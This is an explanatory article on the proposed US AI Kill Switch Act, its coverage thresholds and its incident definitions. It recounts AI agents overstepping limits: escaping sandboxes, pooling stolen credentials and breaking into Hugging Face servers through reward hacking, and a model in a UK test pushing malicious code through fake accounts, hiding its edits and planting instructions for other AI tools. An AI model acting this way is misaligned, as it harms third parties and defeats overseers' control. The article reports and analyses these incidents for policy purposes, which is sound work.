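# The AI Kill Switch Act and the proposed federal power to throttle or shut down AI models

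## What the bill proposes and the events that led to it

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require the largest artificial intelligence companies to keep a working way to shut down their own models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security a new power to order a company to limit a model's use or turn the model off after certain kinds of incident. One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines as an AI system pursuing, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Companies would have to report incidents of this kind within 15 days of learning of them. The bill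 would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and only companies that take in at least $500 million a year from them.

The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. It is often misdated to August because so much of the coverage came that month, during a push to pass it. On 6 August Lieu told the broadcaster CNBC that Congress had to get the bill "across the finish line this year". CNBC's story, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), added to the confusion by saying the bill had been introduced "last week", when it was two weeks old. On 14 August Lieu (2026) published a long article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, which is the fullest statement of his reasons.

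### How companies build, run and sell frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they pass billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called the model's weights. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves, partly by rewarding the outputs the developer wants.

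The finished model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Running the model is called inference, and it takes computing power for each answer and each step in a longer task. Stopping inference stops the model from doing anything, but the weights remain in storage and someone can start the model again. A shutdown under the bill would be reversible in this way, because a company that received an order would have to preserve the weights.

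Most customers never get a copy of a model's weights. They use an app or connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, and the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. The model is only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers also run models internally for research or testing, sometimes with no plan to sell them, and outsiders know little about that use.

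An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, so that it can plan and carry out a task over many steps with little human oversight. One model can run a large number of agents at once, which is how one company's test could look to its targets like an organised attack.

The bill would give the power to intervene to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the cabinet department whose work ranges from border control to disaster relief. Within DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would do most of the work. ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* describes the agency's purpose as securing federal agencies and the country against cyber attack. In its fact sheet, CISA (2023) describes itself as the federal lead for responding to cyber incidents with private companies, and lists training,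 technical help and shared warnings among its services. Under the bill, the Secretary would write rules, publish standards and issue shutdown orders "acting through the Director" of CISA, so an agency that now mostly helps companies would also command a few of them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose model powered the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test.

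The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find a security flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that keep customers from using them for hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. Their only outside connection was an in-house service for fetching software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet through it.

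OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published in August, traces much of the agents' behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. The agents were meant to work alone, but they had turned the package service into a message board, where they left notes, pooled stolen credentials and divided up the work. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions and set about breaking in. Researchers call this sort of cheating reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that still earns the reward.

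The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answer with a simpler cheat. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked whether the solver had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. Redwood Research estimated that about 1,200 agents were involved. In extracts OpenAI published from the agents' written reasoning, one agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Others read the message board, called what they saw there unethical and declined to join.

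News reports and the bill's sponsors disagree about which model carried out the attack. The announcement of the bill names only GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* adds a second model "yet to be released", and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) attributes the attack to ChatGPT, which is a product and was not part of the test. Some of the confusion came from OpenAI's first statement, which mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company issued a correction, saying the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

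OpenAI's technical incident report, published on 26 August, shows that two models took part in the intrusion. The research prototype's agents carried out the main chain of attacks. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working in groups of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part. They reproduced one of the attacks on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. A third model, also internal, attacked only OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July. Of the two models involved in the intrusion, the announcement names GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the prototype, which no customer had ever used.

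Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

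The harm was modest relative to that level of access. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and datasets, and confirmed that its published software was clean. It still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and advise its users to change their access keys. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement. During the attack, the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data.

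Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, flagged a pattern of suspicious signals, and its staff closed the entry points and removed the agents. Staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines.

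OpenAI was slower to catch the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. An alert about OpenAI's own network finally exposed them on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On 20 July, investigators linked the agents to that attack.

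OpenAI then shut the work down in stages. It stopped the running ExploitGym tests soon after the alert and blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. On 25 July the company halted all remaining training and inference connected with the prototype. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed.

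OpenAI was able to turn its models off the whole time, but for about two months it did not recognize that it needed to. The company has since calculated that the monitoring it now runs on its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A legal duty to maintain an off switch would not, by itself, have given the team that warning.

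### When the sponsors drafted the text

The bill's text predates the public disclosure of the hack. Every page of the version on Lieu's website is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that this is three days before Hugging Face's announcement and eight days before OpenAI's. Most coverage nonetheless presents the bill as a response to the hack. CNBC, for example, wrote that Lieu and Moran introduced it "after OpenAI disclosed" the incident, which gives the correct order of events but suggests a causal link.

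That was also, by coincidence, the last day of the intrusion. The final action in Hugging Face's reconstruction took place at 14:14 UTC, or 10:14 a.m. in Washington. If the stamp gives Washington time, the House's drafting software produced the file about three hours later. Neither company had yet said anything in public, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week later. Lieu and Moran cannot have written the bill in response to the intrusion, because they had no public way of knowing about it.

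The hack may have hurried the bill's introduction, which came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Lieu used it to argue for the bill. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes his post from the day of the announcement, in which he called the bill "urgent, common sense legislation" for a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The bill was drafted earlier, which helps explain why it may not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, its best-known example. The text excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began inside a test.

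When the drafters were working on the bill in mid-July, the Commerce Department had already issued its order of 12 June, an export restriction that led Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to take its two most powerful models offline temporarily. The sponsors' announcement cites both the order and the hack. Moran had also introduced a related bill in June to create a federal framework for reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

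### The sponsors' reasons

Lieu is one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI and, by his own account, one of only three members of Congress with a computer science degree. His argument starts with AI agents. In the 23 July announcement, he describes a move from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, such as carrying out financial transactions or controlling transport systems, and warns that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

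In his August article, Lieu uses the Hugging Face case to argue that a model does not need bad intentions to be dangerous. The agents were trying to pass a test, he writes, and this "should scare you more, not less". If he sent his son to buy a $5 gallon of milk with $4, he says, his son would come home without it rather than rob a bank for the missing dollar. Lieu thinks an agent lacks this common sense, and a sandbox built specifically to hold one had failed. He also cites an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a credential mismatch.

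This reading of the incident is broadly fair, but Lieu overstates it when he writes that advanced models "will stop at nothing to complete a task", since some of OpenAI's agents did stop. OpenAI also found that, in the same kind of test, a model tried to compromise the company's infrastructure more than 100 times less often when it ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without those protections, so their conduct is weak evidence of how often a publicly sold model would do the same, but much stronger evidence that a developer can lose track of what its own models are doing.

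Lieu also argues that the June order against Anthropic's models was a "blunt trade instrument" not designed for AI emergencies, and that it left officials with no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users worldwide. Commerce had barred access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Lieu wants a law that sets out the steps in advance, starting with restrictions and allowing a full shutdown only when lesser measures would not be enough. Foreign governments had also noticed the episode. The day before the bill appeared, according to Politico, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

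Lieu cites product recalls as a precedent. The Food and Drug Administration orders contaminated food off the shelves, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders recalls of cars with serious defects. The comparison works well for Anthropic's models, which were on the market when officials decided that their safeguards were too weak, but less well for the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released it.

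Moran's case is shorter and more reassuring. He said in the announcement that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and that stewardship means making sure people can still control what they build. Lieu also insists that the bill would leave companies free to build their models as they like. He closes with the image of brakes, which he says exist to let cars go fast.

Both men's arguments rest on the claim, made in the announcement, that developers of powerful models currently face no requirement to "maintain a functioning ability to intervene" when a system starts behaving dangerously. Lieu's office did not specify whether it meant federal law alone. The claim is consistent with the general situation at the federal level, where Congress has not agreed on a framework for AI, leaving the technology to state laws and general statutes, as Roll Call observed. Even government agencies'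 early access to new models depends on the companies' agreement, according to a press report that Lieu's office reposted.

But Anthropic took two models offline in June and OpenAI shut down a whole family of them in July, though no law required either company to be able to do so. The case for the bill therefore has to be that companies might let this ability decay, or might overestimate it, as they run more copies of more capable models in more places. The sponsors offer little evidence of this. The best available evidence comes from OpenAI's shutdown. Only a small number of its own staff used the prototype involved, yet the company found a version from the same family still running six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

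## Which companies and AI systems the bill would cover

The bill would require few companies to keep an off switch, and two definitions near the end of its text determine which ones. "Covered technology" means an AI system above the $100 million computing threshold, and a "covered entity" is a company that meets the $500 million revenue threshold and two other conditions. Press summaries generally report both figures correctly, but most of the hard cases depend on the wording around them.

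### The computing test

The U.S. House of Representatives text would value a developer's computing power "at the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States", regardless of what the developer actually spent. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine that price. A company that trains models on its own chips, or in a country with cheap electricity, would be treated the same as one that rents the same computing power from an American cloud company. Salaries and data purchases would not count.

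Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) both describe the $100 million threshold as the cost of training a system. The bill uses the broader word "developed", so DHS could also count the computing used in small experiments before the main training run, in abandoned runs and in post-training. If a company spends $1 million adapting another company's open-weight model that took $150 million of computing, the adapted system has still taken more than $100 million to develop. It is less clear how the threshold would apply to a small model trained on a large model's answers.

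Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that cloud companies rent out by the hour. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 40 million GPU-hours, or about 83 days on 20,000 chips. Any use beyond that would exceed the bill's threshold. If the price halved, the same run would cost $50 million, and the same system might fall outside the definition. The bill does not specify which date's price DHS would use. If DHS used the price on the day development ended, a covered system would stay covered. If it used the current price, older systems could gain or lose coverage as prices changed.

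The choice of price index would matter too. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices from mid-October for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An index of completed rentals at specialist cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The figures come from different samples, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but DHS would have to choose a figure. A run of 30 million GPU-hours would cost $82 million at the lower price and $106 million at the higher.

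Prices have already fallen by more than half. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, shows the H100 index falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The table shows how far the line moves at each of these prices.

| Price per H100 hour | Basis | GPU-hours that $100 million buys | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
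| $6.62 | SemiAnalysis index, second half of 2023 | 15 million | 31 days |
| $3.53 | EconoTimes, advertised median, October 2026 | 28 million | 59 days |
| $2.74 | EconoTimes, completed rentals, October 2026 | 36 million | 76 days |
| $2.50 | Illustrative | 40 million | 83 days |
| $1.25 | Illustrative, after a halving | 80 million | 167 days |

GPU rental prices have risen recently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which launched an index of one-year H100 rentals in spring 2026, reported a 40% rise, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also found an increase over the year. Rising prices would push more systems over the $100 million line. If prices fell, the most advanced models would probably still stay above it, because their developers keep using more computing. The systems most likely to drop below it are those of companies a year or so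 behind, which can match an earlier model's abilities for less money.

### The tests a company must meet

A company would have to meet three conditions at once:

- It operates a covered technology, or a larger system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It took at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

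These conditions do not require a company to have developed the AI system, although the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the bill as a requirement on "developers of the most powerful AI systems". Amazon and Microsoft run other developers' models for their cloud customers, and either could qualify if it earned enough from one of those models. So could a software company that uses someone else's model in its product. These companies could still dispute the duty itself, because the bill would require a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and a cloud company could say that a model it hosts belongs to the developer.

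The revenue test is based on gross revenue, so a company that loses money on its models could still meet it. The test also counts the revenue of affiliates, which the bill defines as entities that control the company, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A developer therefore could not avoid the test by splitting its sales among subsidiaries. An outside investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the company, and the bill does not define control.

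Revenue from other products does not count, which makes the test hard to apply to companies that do not sell their models separately. Google builds its models into its search engine and office software, and Meta offers a free AI assistant in apps that earn money from advertising. Some of that income depends on the models, but the bill includes no method for calculating how much.

Revenue is also only a rough guide to how widely people use a model. Phillips reports that AI prices plunged in 2026, partly because of cheaper open-source models and partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged while growth in spending slowed sharply. If that continues, a model could reach a very large number of people without earning its operator $500 million. Revenue is a worse guide to how dangerous a model is, since the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had no customers.

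The bill exempts any entity that operates or offers a covered technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". This exemption would have very little effect at the current thresholds, since a university or hobbyist does not take in half a billion dollars from an AI system. It would matter if DHS lowered or removed the revenue test. The wording is loose enough that a company that sells one model and offers another only to researchers might try to claim the exemption for the whole company. DHS would have good reason to refuse, because any large developer could then exempt itself by setting aside one model for academic use.

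### How DHS could redraw the definitions

The Secretary would have to update both definitions, including the $100 million and $500 million thresholds, by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The bill sets no limit on how far a rule could move the thresholds. A Secretary could lower the revenue threshold to $50 million, or raise both thresholds until only two or three companies remained covered. Companies could argue in court that the power to "update" a definition does not include replacing it with a very different one. The exemption for non-commercial use is the only part that a rule could not override.

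In writing these rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether compliance costs might "unduly burden" small businesses. A company that earns $500 million a year from one AI system is unlikely to be a small business, so this factor makes sense only if the drafters expected that DHS might lower the threshold. The Secretary would also have to weigh the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. That could be a reason to cover a specialised company whose biology model took far less than $100 million of computing. The remaining factors are the capabilities of the systems, how companies deploy them, how they make the weights available, and anything else the Secretary considers relevant.

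There is a good case for revising the dollar figure every year. Chip prices change too much for a fixed figure to keep covering the same kind of system, and Congress rarely amends a statute every year to adjust a number. But companies would be less certain whether the law applied to them, and the department with the power to order shutdowns would also decide who was subject to those orders.

The first deadline is tight because DHS would have only 90 days to write two rules, one for the definitions and one requiring companies to maintain an off switch. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and write a final version, which often takes a year or more. If DHS missed the deadline, the definitions in the bill would still stand, but companies would have no duty to maintain an off switch until DHS issued the second rule.

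### New, unreleased and open-weight models

A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year, but this would probably make no difference for an established developer. Once a company qualifies through one model, the duty extends to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which naturally includes its other models that pass the computing test. But if a startup released its first large model in February 2027 and earned $3 billion from it by December, the bill would not cover the startup until January 2028.

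Developers replace their models quickly, which could complicate the revenue test. The bill covers a company only if it still operates the technology that earned the $500 million. If each version of a model counts as a separate technology, a developer that replaced all its models at the start of a year would have no qualifying revenue from anything it still ran. This problem disappears if "technology" means a continuing product line, such as all the versions of Claude. The bill's definition of an AI system does not settle which meaning applies, so DHS would be wise to do so in its first rule.

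The bill can apply to unreleased models. A company is covered only if it offers a system to third parties, but the definition of a covered technology depends only on the computing used to develop it. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify through the models it sells, and it would then need to be able to shut down its internal models above the $100 million line as well. Broadband Breakfast misreads the definitions when it describes covered systems as "those offered to third parties", which implies that the bill would not reach OpenAI's unreleased prototype, the bill's best-known example.

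The prototype's similarity in size to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it took a comparable amount of computing, but does not prove it. A company could argue for a narrower reading, under which it is a covered entity only for the model that earned the money. The sponsors' announcement offers some support for that reading because it refers to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, but the wording of the duty favours the broader reading. Separately, the exclusion for structured testing may have prevented DHS from acting on the intrusion itself. A developer that kept all its models internal and sold access to none would fall outside the bill, however powerful those models were.

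The bill would probably not cover a company that only releases open weights. Publishing a file for others to download is not operating a system, and a download is not much like a "programmatic interface" or "hosted service". Such a company may also earn very little from the model. Other companies that host the model for paying customers could be covered, but only if each one earned $500 million from it. DHS could try to cover open-weight developers by rule, since the way a developer makes its weights available is one of the factors it must consider. It would then be regulating companies that cannot recall the copies other people already have.

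The bill is harder to apply to a company that qualifies through a closed model and also publishes the weights of another expensive model. Read literally, it would require the company to be able to stop inference on copies that other people run on their own computers. DHS could interpret the duty as covering only copies the company runs itself, which would make compliance possible but leave the other copies uncovered. If DHS applied the literal reading, the largest companies could no longer release weights for models above the $100 million threshold. The sponsors have not presented the bill as a restriction on open-weight models, and adding a sentence to the definitions would settle the question.

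### The companies likely to qualify

Developers rarely publish revenue or computing costs for individual models, so any list involves some guesswork. Anthropic would qualify even if DHS treated every version of its models as a separate technology. SemiAnalysis put its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion by about April 2026. The later figure is roughly $2 billion a month, so a single model that brought in a quarter of it would pass $500 million in one month. Anthropic's leading models very probably pass the computing test too, since the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

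OpenAI almost certainly qualifies too, since ChatGPT and its programming interface earn billions of dollars a year. Google probably does, because it sells access to its Gemini models directly as well as building them into other products. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists these three developers and Elon Musk's xAI as the companies that a separate House draft from June would have subjected to regular audits. xAI's coverage under this bill is less certain because it would depend on how much its Grok models earn by themselves. Meta's would depend on how DHS treated advertising revenue, and Amazon's and Microsoft's on how it treated models they host for others. The initial list might therefore include as few as three companies, or perhaps seven or eight.

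The bill would not exempt Chinese developers, because its definitions do not depend on nationality or require revenue to come from American customers. DHS would value computing done in China at US cloud prices, so cheaper power or subsidised chips would not help a developer stay under the threshold. Large groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance are the most likely to be covered, because they run their own models for many customers and the bill would count their affiliates' revenue from those models.

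The Chinese models best known in the United States may be harder for the bill to cover. SemiAnalysis credits GLM and Kimi K2.5, two open-weight families from smaller Chinese companies, with a surge in the use of open models. Customers can run these models without paying the developer, so that use would add nothing to the developer's revenue.

Even if a Chinese company met every condition, DHS would have trouble making it comply. The bill would allow investigations outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law", and a company with no American offices or assets could ignore an order or a fine. DHS would find it much easier to act against an American cloud company hosting a Chinese model, but the bill would cover that company only if it earned $500 million a year from the model.

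## Which events would allow the government to step in

DHS could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The U.S. House text lists four kinds, and the same list would determine which events a company has to report. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" would not count.

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology | None |
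| Serious unintended harm | The technology does something that a developer or operator did not intend, and this causes the harm | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment | The technology hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss-of-control scenario | The technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

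Only the second kind has a threshold of harm, so DHS could act on an incident that caused no harm. In the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a power over any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the word "catastrophic" does not appear in the bill. DHS would only have to show that an incident on the list had happened, not that the system could cause a catastrophe.

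News reports have added conditions that are not in the bill. Rozen described loss of control as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the definition does not mention risk. Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, wrote that any threat to national security would qualify, but that is not on the list. Fox News concluded that the thresholds are far above "an embarrassing chatbot answer or a routine software failure". That is right about the embarrassing answer, which involves no unintended goal or concealment, but a routine failure by an AI agent could well count.

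### What each definition would cover

The first kind does not depend on who interferes. A model disabling its own off switch would qualify. On a plain reading, so would an employee blocking the company's instruction to turn a model off, or a hacker doing the same from outside. The bill does not specify whose instruction counts, so it could be DHS's, the company's or perhaps a customer's. "Sabotage" implies intent, but "interference" may not, so a software fault that kept a model running might be enough. A company that resisted an emergency order would arguably cause a second covered incident.

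The second kind could include some deliberate misuse. Suppose a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's network and ten patients die. The bill requires only that the conduct be unintended by "a developer or operator", and the developer did not intend it. The developer could reply that the criminal was the operator and did intend it, since the bill does not define "operator". But the bill lists operators and users separately elsewhere, which suggests that a person who only types requests is a user.

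The harm could also be difficult to count. If a model gave bad medical advice to thousands of people and ten of them died over a year, DHS would have to decide whether the deaths counted as one occurrence or ten. The bill also does not specify whether "economic damages" include indirect losses such as lost sales, which could raise the total for an incident from $20 million to $100 million.

Concealment would include an agent deleting its activity logs or disguising its actions from monitoring software. It would probably not include sandbagging, the form of concealment that researchers discuss most, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test so that its developers underestimate its capabilities. Sandbagging normally happens during structured testing, which the bill excludes.

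The fourth kind, the loss-of-control scenario, is the broadest, because it depends only on whether the developer or operator intended the goal. The bill gives four examples:

- The technology behaves contrary to the developer's or operator's instructions in a context related to critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context".
- It alters operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation.
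- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It gains access to its own model weights without authorisation.

### How minor an unintended goal could be

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault that is making a software test fail, and the agent edits the test so that it passes. The agent has pursued a passing test instead of the working software the programmer wanted. This is reward hacking, the same type of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but on a tiny scale and in ordinary paid use. Read literally, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers this case.

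A company could reasonably argue against that reading in two ways. It could say that the agent was pursuing the goal it was given and only chose a bad way to reach it. It could also argue that the phrase "loss of control" and the four examples show that Congress had more serious events in mind. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples beside it.

Both arguments are open to doubt. Most of the examples describe means, since a model usually alters a safety restriction because it blocks something else the model is trying to do. If an unintended means could never count as an unintended goal, those examples would apply to almost nothing. Only the first example mentions high stakes, and the drafters would not have needed to mention them there if every loss-of-control scenario already required them. An agent that gave itself permission to install software, against its operator's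 settings, would match the second example quite closely.

DHS could not do much about an event like this, because an order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It would be hard to justify shutting down a model just because one agent edited a test. But the reporting duty has no such limit, so a developer with millions of agents could owe DHS a report on every small deviation it learned about, and a missed report could cost up to $2 million a day. The bill forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, and a company might argue that failing to report a trivial incident is a trivial violation.

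DHS could reduce the problem by explaining in its reporting rule which incidents it wants reported. It would have no express power to rewrite the definition, because the Secretary's annual updates apply only to "covered entity" and "covered technology".

### Why a warning would not be enough

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". An intelligence warning or an alarming test result would not be enough. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part about the off switch. When writing the off-switch rule, the Secretary would have to consider a framework of graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses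 a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but neither part of that description matches the test for an order.

Three kinds of incident would meet the requirement without causing any harm. If an agent disabled its monitoring software, DHS could issue an order that day, before the agent had done anything else. The bill would in effect treat early signs of lost control as incidents. It would not address dangers that lack these signs, such as a model that works as its developer intended but is very useful to criminals.

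### What counts as testing

The testing exclusion is sensible because red-teamers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, so that developers can correct it before customers see it. If every success in a red-teaming exercise were a covered incident, companies would have a reason to test less. In the announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, supports the bill partly because models in "controlled testing" had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The bill would not treat those results as covered incidents, nor should it if the tests contained the behaviour.

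The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. It does not define "other structured testing". Since red-teaming is a type of structured testing, "other" structured testing must lack at least one of those three features, which could be the controlled environment.

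Companies could try to stretch this wording to cover product releases. Software companies often release a new version to a fraction of their customers and compare the results, which is a structured test on real people. DHS would surely resist a reading that exempted such releases. The wording could also be too narrow to cover training. Developers train agents on practice tasks that can look much like tests, but training is not testing, so an escape during training might allow the government to step in when the same escape during an evaluation would not.

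The testing exclusion applies even to the kind of incident defined by deaths and damage. On the broadest reading, an agent that escaped from a test and did $1 billion of damage would not have caused a covered incident. A court would hesitate to accept that result, and this is the best argument for reading the exclusion more narrowly, so that it ends once a test affects people outside it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

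OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face's servers during a structured test. Fox News judged that the bill would "probably not" have applied, because the agents acted during an internal evaluation. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* goes further, arguing that the bill excludes "the exact scenarios" that prompted it. The facts support this reading, since the agents were working on their test tasks throughout and OpenAI was still running the test when they attacked.

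The other reading is that the agents' actions no longer met the definition of red-teaming once they left their controlled environment, because Hugging Face's production servers were not part of the test and OpenAI did not control them. If DHS accepted that argument, it could easily find a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company, and they had got around its network restrictions. The intrusion would not count as serious unintended harm, because it killed nobody and its known costs, mainly rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, seem far below $100 million.

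The exclusion probably applies under the current wording. Even if the escape ended the red-teaming, the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which does not require a controlled environment. DHS would have good reason to read the exclusion more narrowly, since that fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI would have a strong case in court.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

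The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, had a similar incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It was testing seven models on simulated networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, one of the two Anthropic models that the government had restricted in June, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

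In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake accounts and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

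The exclusion looks stronger here than in OpenAI's case, although AISI's account supports both readings of it. AISI planned the exercise and opened the internet connection itself to measure what the models could do, which is structured testing by almost any definition. It calls the exercise a "controlled evaluation" and stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox, so it is hard to argue that these agents had left their test, as one could argue about OpenAI's. But AISI also describes action "on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations", and the maintainer was not part of a simulation and had not agreed to take part in a test.

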